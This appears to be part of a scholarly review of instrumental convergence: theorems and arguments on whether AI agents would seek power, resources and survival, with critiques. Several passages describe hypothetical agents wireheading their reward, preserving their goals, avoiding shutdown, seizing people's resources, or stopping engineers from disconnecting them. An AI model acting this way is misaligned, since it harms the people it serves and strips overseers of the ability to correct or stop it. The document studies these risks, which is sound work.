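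The two sides therefore disagree less about dangerous machines than the paper's conclusion suggests. A maximiser, as defined at the start, ranks outcomes by the utility function it has when it chooses, so it will keep that function unless changing it leads to better outcomes by the same function. The timing problem does not affect this result, but it does make it harder to conclude that an agent will protect its goal just because it is intelligent and has one.

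In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what happens if an agent's desires are chosen at random. He finds that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom supposed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* cites both Gallow and Southan's paper as criticism of the argument from instrumental convergence, but the two disagree on this point. The nature of goals also remains in dispute. One of the forum critics thought that a goal must work like a desire, steering the agent's decisions towards the outcome, whereas Southan defined it as an end that an agent intends to bring about. Southan said he was writing another paper on the question.

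### Agents that control their own reward

A chess robot probably has a memory register that records how many games it has won. If its utility function refers to the number in the register, the robot will do best to increase the number directly and stop playing chess. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains kept pressing a lever and refused food. Omohundro argues that the problem does not arise if the utility function refers to the games themselves.

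However, many designs depend on a signal. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what several idealised learning agents would do if they could alter their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent acts on the world and writes a program for the box. The box runs this program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent receives the result.

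One of the agents tries to maximise a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), because without a box the ordinary rewards could at best all be 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

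P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, for example, it will do so by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

An agent with a goal defined by its observations also uses the box to show itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. An agent whose goal is to predict its observations shows itself something predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge is the exception, because it learns most from observations it did not expect and soon has nothing left to learn from a program it wrote itself.

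Once the reward-seeking agent has fixed its reward at 1, nothing in the outside world can increase it. But the agent can still have a reason to act on the world if the environment can rewrite its program. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only alternative program always sets the reward to 0. The agent then receives the maximum reward exactly when its original program is intact, so its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its program.

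The agent is also well placed to defend itself, because it has replaced only its reward signal and can still receive accurate information about everything else. The agents that seek predictions or particular observations are less able to defend themselves, because they have to block out the world to deceive themselves. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

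Dewey (2011) concludes in *Learning What to Value* that even an agent that aims only to reward itself may continue to acquire energy, space, time and freedom from interference, so that nobody can stop it. Its only interest in people would be whether they might cut off its power. That could still make the agent dangerous, because a little more security always adds a little more expected reward. The 32-clip agent keeps checking for the same reason.

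*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cautions that a reward-seeking agent like today's may not model itself, in which case it can't protect or improve its hardware and may never become superintelligent. Ring and Orseau's result depends on an agent that can learn that its program is part of the world and might be changed. An agent without this knowledge might take control of its reward and then do nothing to stop someone unplugging it.

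Ring and Orseau concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, because it does not deceive itself. But Hibbard pointed out that such an agent would still have the usual instrumental reasons for action. It could learn more with more sensors and computers, and nothing in its utility function would count against taking them from people.

### Drives or unintended actions

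Hibbard also thought that "drives" and "instrumental goals" were the wrong names for this behaviour, and proposed "unintended instrumental actions". A utility maximiser has no goals except those in its utility function. It spies, lies or defends itself only if doing so raises expected utility. If people prefer a future in which AI systems don't spy or lie, some utility function expresses that preference. Others besides Bostrom and Hibbard have criticised "drive", and *Instrumental succession* notes that some also object to Omohundro's use of "want" and "try".

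Hibbard's term doesn't suggest an urge to survive, so it makes exceptions easier to understand, such as the paperclip maximiser that melts itself down. It also puts the responsibility on the designers, who chose the utility function. Hibbard did not think they could deal with such actions one at a time, because there are too many and some are too subtle to foresee.

"Unintended" is not always accurate, though, since the engineers of a delivery robot may intend it to avoid lorries. "Action" is also an awkward word for something that can organise a long plan, such as spending seven periods building machines before making any paperclips. "Instrumental goal" describes such a plan better, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the agent values the machines for their own sake.

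## Mathematical results on resources and power

The arguments so far have relied on examples, such as a chess robot, a paperclip factory and a machine sent to fetch coffee. Several researchers have tried to replace these examples with theorems. The theorems explain much more clearly what would help an agent and why, but each depends on a simplified model of the agent and its world. Alexander Turner, who proved the best known of them, now thinks the model he used was misleading.

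### Regions and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to answer people who expect a powerful machine to leave humanity alone because it has no interest in us. Their model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its present state. The agent also has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions. Some actions require particular resources, and actions can consume or produce resources. These can include technology or the means of travelling to a region that the agent can't yet affect.

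The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

If one of these terms is the same whatever happens in its region, the agent is indifferent to that region, and anything it does there is purely instrumental.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action within a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources the agent puts in and produces new ones. Their example is building solar panels, which uses energy at first but returns it later. Their formal definition is stricter than this example because every step has to return what it used. If the agent is indifferent to the region and can spare the resources, a cheap lunch can't reduce its utility, so at least one of its best strategies will include taking something from the region. The agent would gain nothing by staying away, though it might still do so.

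A stronger theorem applies when a region's resources are useful. If they would allow a strategy worth more than the highest utility the agent can achieve in the other regions without them, *every* best strategy takes something from that region.

This is still true if the agent cares about the region, but not very much. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states, and let w be the utility that the agent could achieve elsewhere with the region's resources. The agent is certain to take something if

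w > u + Δ

Suppose that an agent can make 100 paperclips from its own materials, or 130 if it cuts down a forest for fuel. If the agent is indifferent to the forest, it cuts it down. If it values a standing forest as much as 20 paperclips and a bare hillside at nothing, it still cuts the forest down, because 130 is more than 120. If it values the forest as much as 40 paperclips, it keeps the forest, because 140 is more than 130. In general, the agent keeps the forest only if the forest is worth more to it than the extra paperclips it could make by cutting it down.

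Even an agent that cares a lot about a region may be bad for the people in it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can gain a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted more heavily in some regions than in others.

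In a simple example, people live in a region that reads 0110, and they like it that way. The agent's own region reads 0000, and each 1 there is worth one point. If the agent leaves the people alone, it has to burn two of its own cells to change the other two, which gives it 2 points. If it is indifferent to the people's region, it does better to burn all four cells there and change all four of its own, which gives it 4 points and leaves the people's region as XXXX, where X marks a burned cell.

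If each 1 in the people's region is worth 2 points to the agent, it burns some of its own cells for energy and turns the people's region into 1111. In both cases, the people lose the pattern they liked because the agent's utility function gives that pattern no weight.

### Trade and seizure

The model also covers trade, which is another way for the agent to get resources from a region. The agent will trade with the people there as long as trade brings in more than force would.

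For example, suppose that a region contains resources worth 800 to the agent. Trade would eventually bring in 300 of this, while conquest would use up resources worth 600 and leave a net gain of 200, so the agent trades. If the agent later becomes strong enough to conquer the region using only 100, it would gain 700 by conquest and no longer have any reason to trade.

Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall argued that trade and cooperation are also convergent instrumental goals, and that intelligent machines would therefore behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. For a much more powerful one, they think trade would bring in far less than rearranging the region by force. This is plausible for sunlight and metal, but less obvious for things that people make only when they are free and willing. Even so, a superintelligence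 could presumably make most of those itself.

In the model, an agent that can strip both the asteroids and the Earth will strip both, unless stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it does. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre stores about 100 million more. The result counts against another argument for optimism, made by the physicist Frank Tipler, that powerful machines won't bother with our resources because space contains so many.

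This reply depends on the model's assumption that the agent can act in every region at every step, so working on the asteroids never distracts it from the Earth. That assumption may not be realistic. An agent with limited attention might go to the richest places first and reach the Earth late or never.

The model has other limits. Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, so the model can't represent smoke drifting from a burning region into the next. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so its death or an improvement in its reasoning is awkward to represent. Other agents appear only as part of how a region responds, on the assumption that the agent can predict them.

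Turner raised a more basic objection in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal account of his own results. He asked what "resources" are and why an AI's utility function must depend on them. This isn't quite fair, because utility in the model depends on the states of the regions and not directly on resources. But the model does assume that resources exist, and the stronger theorems apply only where having more of them makes a better strategy possible. A sceptic about instrumental convergence would want an argument that this condition holds.

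### Markov decision processes and POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to do without resources altogether. They used a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent's environment in reinforcement learning, which is the training of AI systems by reward. It consists of:

- a set of states, such as the possible screens of a video game
- a set of actions
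- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action
- a reward for being in each state
- a discount rate γ, the weight of reward at the next step relative to reward now.

The past matters only through the present state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward. Turner and his co-authors keep the states, actions and probabilities fixed and ask which actions are optimal as the rewards vary.

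They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do on average if someone gave it a goal at random:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from a probability distribution, and E is the average over that distribution. V\*(s, γ) is the expected total discounted reward from state s onwards under an optimal policy for R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over it. The factor at the front turns the total into an average per step, which stops POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

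Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, because that is the average reward. If it can choose one of two states and stay there, it takes the better one, and the better of two random numbers averages 2/3. With *n* states to choose from, its POWER is n / (n + 1).

POWER matches many ordinary judgements about power. Money increases a person's POWER because it helps with many goals, but it would do less for someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. POWER also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If one flatmate chooses where to eat tonight and the other chooses where they will live next year, the first has more POWER when the discount factor γ is close to 0, and the second has more when γ is close to 1.

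POWER also depends on the choice of distribution. If only one state ever carries a reward, that state has the most POWER, even if it is a dead end. To show that dead ends generally have less POWER, Turner and his co-authors needed an argument that doesn't depend on a particular distribution.

### Counting goals by swapping rewards

Suppose a robot can either press its own off button, which turns it off forever, or go through a door into a hall. From the hall, it can settle permanently in the kitchen, the library or the workshop. It cares only about its long-run average reward, and exactly one of the four final states gives a reward.

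| State that gives the reward | Better first action |
|---|---|
| Off | Press the button |
| Kitchen | Go through the door |
| Library | Go through the door |
| Workshop | Go through the door |

If the four cases are equally likely, going through the door is better three times out of four. This is because the door leads to more of the places where the reward might be, not because anyone has given the robot a desire to survive.

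The argument also works when more than one state has a reward. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0 to the four states. In six of these, being off gets the 10, so the robot should press the button. In any of those six, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the kitchen, library or workshop produces an assignment in which the robot should go through the door. No two of these swaps produce the same assignment, so each assignment that favours the button corresponds to three that favour the door, which accounts for the other 18.

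Turner and his co-authors generalise this using orbits, where the orbit of a reward function is the set of all its rearrangements. Suppose that swapping some states turns one action's set of options into part of another action's larger set. Then, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the action with more options as favour the other. They conjectured that at least 500 times as many reward functions would favour an action with 500 times as many options, but did not prove it in that paper.

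Some of the results hold at every discount rate, but they require a very close match between the two sets of options. The more widely applicable results concern agents that maximise long-run average reward. In the example, a robot that cared only about the next step would compare the rewards for being off and for standing in the hall, and each would be higher for half of the goals. As the robot cares more about the future, the share of goals that favour the door rises from a half to three-quarters.

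The theorem applies to shutdown whenever a model represents it as a single state that the agent can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other situations the agent could settle into. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes a similar position in noughts and crosses, where one move continues the game and every other move ends it. If the agent cares enough about the future, continuing is best for 50% of goals and each of the other moves is best for 10%.

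The same reasoning can favour harmless behaviour. A robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because an intact vase leaves more options than a broken one.

An optimal agent doesn't always move to the state with the most POWER. A traveller can reach every line from the central station, but going there is a detour if most of the places they might want to visit are on the local line. Turner and his co-authors describe an environment like this, in which one first move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal with probability 2/3. An agent also has to use up its options at some point, just as the paperclip maker with ten periods stops building machines after the seventh.

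Turner at first made a related mistake. He reported on the Alignment Forum, where he posts as TurnTrout, that the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had found a subtle problem in his original interpretation of the theorem. He explained the problem using the example of a person who can either go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third.

### Decision-makers that do not maximise

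Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found that the swapping argument needs only what they call retargetability, so it also applies to agents that are not optimal. A way of making decisions is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever it leads to death, some rearrangement of the agent's goal would make it lead to survival instead.

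In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the player either dies to the ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. These outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, two for each utility that dying can have. The table gives the probability that the player gets a piece of fruit.

| How the agent decides | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
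| Picks the highest utility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Picks the lowest utility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks at random, strongly favouring higher utility | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent in the last row is a satisficer, which accepts any outcome that is good enough. No utility function makes it more likely to die than to survive, but some make the two equally likely. The agent that tries to do as badly as possible also survives in four cases out of six.

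Turner and Tadepalli also proved the earlier conjecture about numbers. Suppose each goal that makes the agent choose death has *n* rearrangements that make it choose survival, and no two such goals share any of these rearrangements. Then survival is at least as likely as death for at least n / (n + 1) of the goals in each orbit. In the robot example, *n* is 3, which gives the same three-quarters as before.

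This result is much more general, but it stretches the meaning of "seek". An agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times in three, so it also counts as tending to seek power, even though it isn't trying to do anything. For that agent, the theorem amounts to saying that a random choice usually comes from the larger group. This tendency would be worrying only in an agent that could recognise obstacles to its goal and work around them.

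The result also depends on whether the agent's goal concerns its actions or their later outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli use the opening of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player has five possible actions, as an example. Suppose that four of them would kill the player and only climbing down the ladder is safe. If rewards are assigned to the actions themselves, most ways of assigning them lead to death, because more of the actions are deadly than safe. If rewards are assigned to later outcomes, most ways of assigning them lead down the ladder, because a living player can bring about many more outcomes.

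Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too little to leave the first room, so no change to the reward can make it go elsewhere. A later algorithm called Go-Explore can explore much more of the game, and changing the value of the game's treasures can send it to a different room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that real-world agents have seemed safe so far partly because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. They expect that once training methods are good enough, most settings of the reward will produce agents that seek power.

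They say the theorems give no cause for concern if the AI shares people's interests, can't be retargeted at all, or has a goal about individual actions rather than outcomes. For example, no change of goal can redirect a program that always presses the same key.

### Trained agents and the off switch

People give an AI its goals by training it, which rules out many goals, rather than by shuffling rewards at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the tendency to avoid shutdown would remain after training.

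The analysis begins with the set of reward functions that are compatible with training, meaning those for which everything the agent did in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour was compatible with both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

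Training does not constrain the reward for states that the agent never visited. Rearranging those rewards therefore produces a reward function that is still compatible with everything the agent did in training. Krakovna and Kramar apply the swapping argument only to these states.

Suppose the trained agent is in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. It can collect the reward for being shut down only once, but it can return repeatedly to some of the other states. Say shutdown is worth 5, one of these other states is worth 2 per visit, and discounting makes all the agent's visits to that state worth as much as two undiscounted visits. Those visits are worth 4 in total, so the agent accepts shutdown. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 2 and staying on is worth 10, so the agent avoids shutdown.

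Each state the agent can keep returning to allows another swap like this, provided the visits count for more than one in total. If there are *n* such states, at least n / (n + 1) of the compatible goals make the agent avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine.

Krakovna and Kramar are open about what they have assumed:

- The agent learns a goal during training, and learns it at random from the compatible set.
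- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative. If every step of staying on carried a penalty, the agent would have a reason to welcome shutdown.
- The agent gives enough weight to the future.
- It can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

The result depends mostly on the first and last of these assumptions. Training methods favour some goals over others, so there is little reason to expect all the compatible goals to be equally likely. An agent that had often experienced shutdown in training, and had learned to accept it, would probably carry some of that acceptance over to a new situation. The last assumption means that training does not determine the reward for anything the agent can still reach. The theorem is therefore a useful warning about gaps in training, but the 90% is not an estimate of how often a real system would resist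 being switched off.

### Which goals count and how to describe the world

All the swapping arguments give equal weight to every rearrangement of a goal. Turner and his co-authors acknowledge that some rearrangements may be much more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. If someone takes a sensible goal for a cleaning robot and shuffles its rewards among all possible states of the house, almost every result will be nonsense, such as a large reward for one particular arrangement of dust. Rewards for switching off when asked are a small share of these rearrangements, but a designer could specify one in a single line.

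They reply that it may still be hard to specify a goal that gives no incentive for bad kinds of power-seeking. Counting rearrangements can't establish this, because it is a claim about how difficult design is.

The count also depends on how the states are described. In the robot example, being off is one state. If the description distinguished five ways of being off, perhaps by the position of the robot's arm, and the robot could choose among them, the off button would lead to five final states and the door to three. Pressing the button would then be the better choice for most goals.

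A critic of the theorem sharpened the problem with an example in which the state includes a complete log of the agent's actions. The log keeps recording even if the agent is in a box and can affect nothing else. With two possible actions at each of three steps, there are eight possible logs, and four of them follow each first action. If every log can have its own reward, no first action has an advantage, whatever it does to the rest of the world. Adding a harmless log therefore seems to eliminate instrumental convergence.

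Turner accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion. He argued that the states an agent distinguishes depend on how its designers built it and on how the world works, so critics can't add extra versions of death arbitrarily. He also argued that the goals people want to give machines have a good deal of structure and seldom depend on the exact sequence of buttons pressed. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that the results depend on facts about real designs and goals, which a theorem about all rearrangements doesn't supply.

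### Turner's change of mind and behaviour at the optimum

The other main limitation of Turner's first theorems is that they concern optimal policies. An optimal policy takes the best possible action in every state, which no real agent can do outside very simple environments. Turner and his co-authors give the example of a lottery, where some policy would have you pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win.

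One proposed version of POWER counts only the policies an agent knows about. Suppose an environment has five final states, with rewards drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent that moves at random expects a reward of 1/2. If it knows how to reach three of the states, it expects 3/4, and if it knows how to reach all five, it expects 5/6. The agent gains power by learning, even though its environment has not changed. The main theorems on POWER, however, are about agents that already know every available policy.

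A fellow researcher told Turner early on that it was misguided to think about optimal policies. The arrangement of neurons that maximised people's descendants would probably have them born knowing enormous amounts, but that doesn't help predict what people do. Finding the optimal policy in an environment like the real world would require unlimited computing power, and an agent with that much would work so differently from ordinary intelligence that studying it could be misleading.

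Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that the critic had been "very right" and that failing to listen had been a serious error. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that the paper was "practically irrelevant to alignment".

Turner's main reason was that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, whereas in practice reward is a signal that training methods use to adjust an AI system. The resulting system need not be trying to get reward, or anything else that the reward function describes. A dog trained with biscuits, for example, may come to enjoy fetching sticks for its own sake. Turner still thought that the theorems could be informative about a system that plans using goals of its own. He regarded the later work on retargetability as more realistic, partly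 because it deals with what training produces and doesn't assume an optimal policy.

He originally defended studying optimal policies on the grounds that researchers design many training methods to move an agent towards one, and have proved that some simple methods eventually get there. If a proposed AI system would be dangerous with an optimal policy, he argued, anyone who expects it to be safe in practice should be able to explain what will stop it before it reaches that point. The critic answered that the proofs cover almost none of the methods people use for serious applications, and that one can say useful things about a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft* without knowing anything about optimal play.

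Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer a more modest defence. Their model can't show which strategies a limited agent will discover, but it gives some idea of what the agent would do if it discovered a way to strip a region of its resources. Some of these discoveries may not be difficult. A person can see that a machine usually achieves less when it is off, so a more capable machine with a goal could presumably see this too, even if its policy were far from optimal.

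This seems to me the right way to read the theorems about optimal behaviour.

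## From "power is useful" to "AI systems will seek power"

An agent can see that power would help it and still make no attempt to get any. Gallow gives himself as an example. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time it would take, and he might well fail. The theorems about resources and options describe what would help an agent. Anyone who wants to predict that AI systems will take power from people has to defend four claims:

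1. Power helps with most final goals.
2. Advanced AI systems will have goals and choose the actions that best achieve them.
3. Such a system will not want anything else strongly enough to hold it back.
4. It will seek enough power to be catastrophic for people.

### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a leading version of the argument. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand how power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith's premises are that by 2070:

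1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would, but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
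6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about 5% for the whole argument. He raised this estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence to argue that unintended power-seeking will be hard to avoid. Suppose an AI system runs the electricity grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one of them during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but it wouldn't threaten humanity's future. The system would be much more dangerous if it broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or stopped engineers from disconnecting it. He claims that if a system like this makes plans in pursuit of flawed goals, we should expect it to also seek power its designers did not intend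 it to have, in some circumstances.

Carlsmith accepts that there could be exceptions. Training might discourage the grid system from considering plans that involve seeking power. But he calls this "a delicate dance", because the system would understand the world well enough to see that power would help, and would have to ignore this consistently.

Some critics object that most people are intelligent and make plans, but don't seek much power. Carlsmith replies that whether people seek power depends on how easily they can get it. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

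This is consistent with Gallow's example, because the only difference is the downside of gaining power. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that this downside would be small for an advanced AI. Gallow warns against assuming this. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that a superintelligence would face only small downsides is already assuming something about its desires.

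### When one option gives more power than another

The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines the claim that power helps with most goals in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His framework is more general than those of the earlier theorems. The agent moves through a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

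Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals with a "random agent", a maximiser with a randomly drawn utility function. The draw has to treat all outcomes alike and can't exclude any range of utility functions in advance, but it has zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything. Suppose that some ranking puts situation A above situation B, and the agent has to choose between them. The ranking is

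- weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B
- strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose A
- absolutely convergent if it chooses A with probability 1.

The condition has to hold for every permitted way of drawing the utility function. Tarsney then tests four definitions of "more power".

| A gives more power than B if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers all of B's lotteries and some others | Strict |
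| A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction | Absolute |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and some others, after someone relabels the outcomes | Weak |
| A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction, after someone relabels the outcomes | Strict |

Money, energy and computing power come closest to fitting the second definition, because they can help with almost anything. If they did fit it, every random agent would take at least a small risk to get them. But in practice most choices close off some possibilities and open up others, so the first two definitions seldom apply exactly.

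Tarsney also proves that no ranking that covers every pair of situations can be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The "veto" lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The "boost" lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table shows the expected utility of each option for two agents.

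| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto because it protects against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the boost because it raises the chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can say which option gives more power, in a sense that would predict the choice, without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

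Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No maximiser can do better, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so a maximiser that would otherwise have very little influence might sacrifice a lot to get it. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining that much power. It may predict little about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and pursuing power is usually risky.

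An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way.

The philosopher Nate Sharadin makes a more basic objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024). He argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and that neither of the two main kinds of account, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports a dangerous version of the thesis. Supporters could answer that a means promotes a maximiser's goal if it raises expected utility. This works for Tarsney's random agents, but it makes the argument depend even more on the claim that AI systems will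 be maximisers.

### Agents with randomly chosen desires

Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if we knew nothing about its desires. Gallow assigns each way the world could turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy Sia. The average is the same for every world, numbers above and below it are equally likely, and the numbers are independent of each other.

If Sia has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options, or several choices in a row, Gallow finds three biases:

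- *Sia tends to leave less to chance.* An option with several possible results has an expected utility that averages several random numbers, so it is usually middling. The best of many options is usually an extreme one. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of an option's expected utility is proportional to √(Σ P(W)²), where P(W) is the probability of each world W if Sia picks that option. The square root is 1 for a certain result, 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two worlds and 0.5 for an even draw among four.
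- *Sia tends to keep its desires.* Suppose that it can keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it gets the better of two random numbers, and if it changes them, it gets a single one. When all three numbers come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three.
- *Sia tends to choose what allows more choices later.* Suppose that someone offers it a different prize on each of five days, and it can take only one. It will take the first prize only if it likes that one best, so it waits four times out of five.

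Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, better technology or more resources. He gives an example in which liking to have choices can make an agent, Sia, more likely to risk its survival. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more possible choices, a Sia that picks a whole plan in advance and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

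A bias towards having choices doesn't clearly give Sia a reason to get rid of people either. People might threaten its existence, but they also tend to force decisions on it, so it might face fewer choices without them. Trying to eliminate them would also leave a lot to chance, because the result could depend on how they fought back.

Even a real bias toward an action may not make that action likely. People asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few will say either.

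The best reply to Gallow is that comparing options two at a time can hide instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent has ten possible plans. Nine begin with building better tools and then pursue different things, and one uses no tools. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, the tool-free plan has an even chance of beating any one of the others, but there is a nine in ten chance that the best plan begins with building tools.

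Gallow's bias towards later choices already allows for this effect. In an online exchange about a similar case, Gallow answered that more plans may begin with the investment, but that those plans also leave more to chance. He said he had "no idea which of these biases will win out".

An agent's desires for different worlds are also unlikely to be independent. A paperclip maximiser that likes a world with a million clips will also like one with a million and one. Gallow accepts that his probability distribution is the right place to object, but asks critics which distribution they would use instead. The challenge is fair, because any answer involves assumptions about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and the prediction would then no longer follow from ignorance about those goals.

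### Whether AI systems maximise anything

Both Gallow and Tarsney assume that the agent is a maximiser. Omohundro defended this assumption by arguing that other agents can exploit any agent that does not behave like a maximiser. Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments and cites criticism by the philosophers Adam Bales and Elliott Thornley. Bales argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that the need to avoid exploitation does not show that advanced AI will act like a maximiser.

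An agent can avoid being exploited without being a maximiser if it leaves some options unranked. Suppose it prefers a painting plus £1 to the painting alone, but has no preference between a piano and either of these. No utility function fits these preferences, because the piano would need the same utility as both the painting alone and the painting plus £1, and the agent prefers one of those to the other.

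The agent can avoid being cheated by following a simple rule, which is never to accept anything worse than something it has already given up. Without this rule, it could swap the painting and £1 for the piano, then the piano for the painting, and end up a pound poorer. An agent that follows the rule would make the first swap but refuse the second.

This is a good objection to Omohundro's argument, but it is less damaging to instrumental convergence. The agent still prefers an extra pound to nothing, so it has a use for money. Carlsmith tries not to rely on utility maximisation. His argument requires only that AI systems make plans to achieve their goals and know that power would help.

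That requirement is weaker but still open to dispute. Carlsmith says that this part of his argument is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead. People might show that AI systems plan in some loose sense, and then draw conclusions that follow only for systems that plan in a stricter sense.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested, in a discussion of Turner's theorems, that training might be good at producing agents that follow rules about how to act but bad at producing agents that plan for outcomes. The rule-followers could do well on almost every task their designers set without ever developing convergent instrumental goals.

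Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar criticism in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), based on more than a decade of work on AI systems. He argues that predictions of inevitable disaster rest on a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says Anthropic's researchers have found that the models are much more psychologically complex. Amodei still thinks power-seeking could be a real risk, but he doesn't think it follows from high-level incentives alone.

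For example, a programming system might understand that taking over the world would slightly increase its chance of finishing a piece of software, and still just write the code. Rewarding it for writing code during training needn't make it care about maximising the probability that the software exists.

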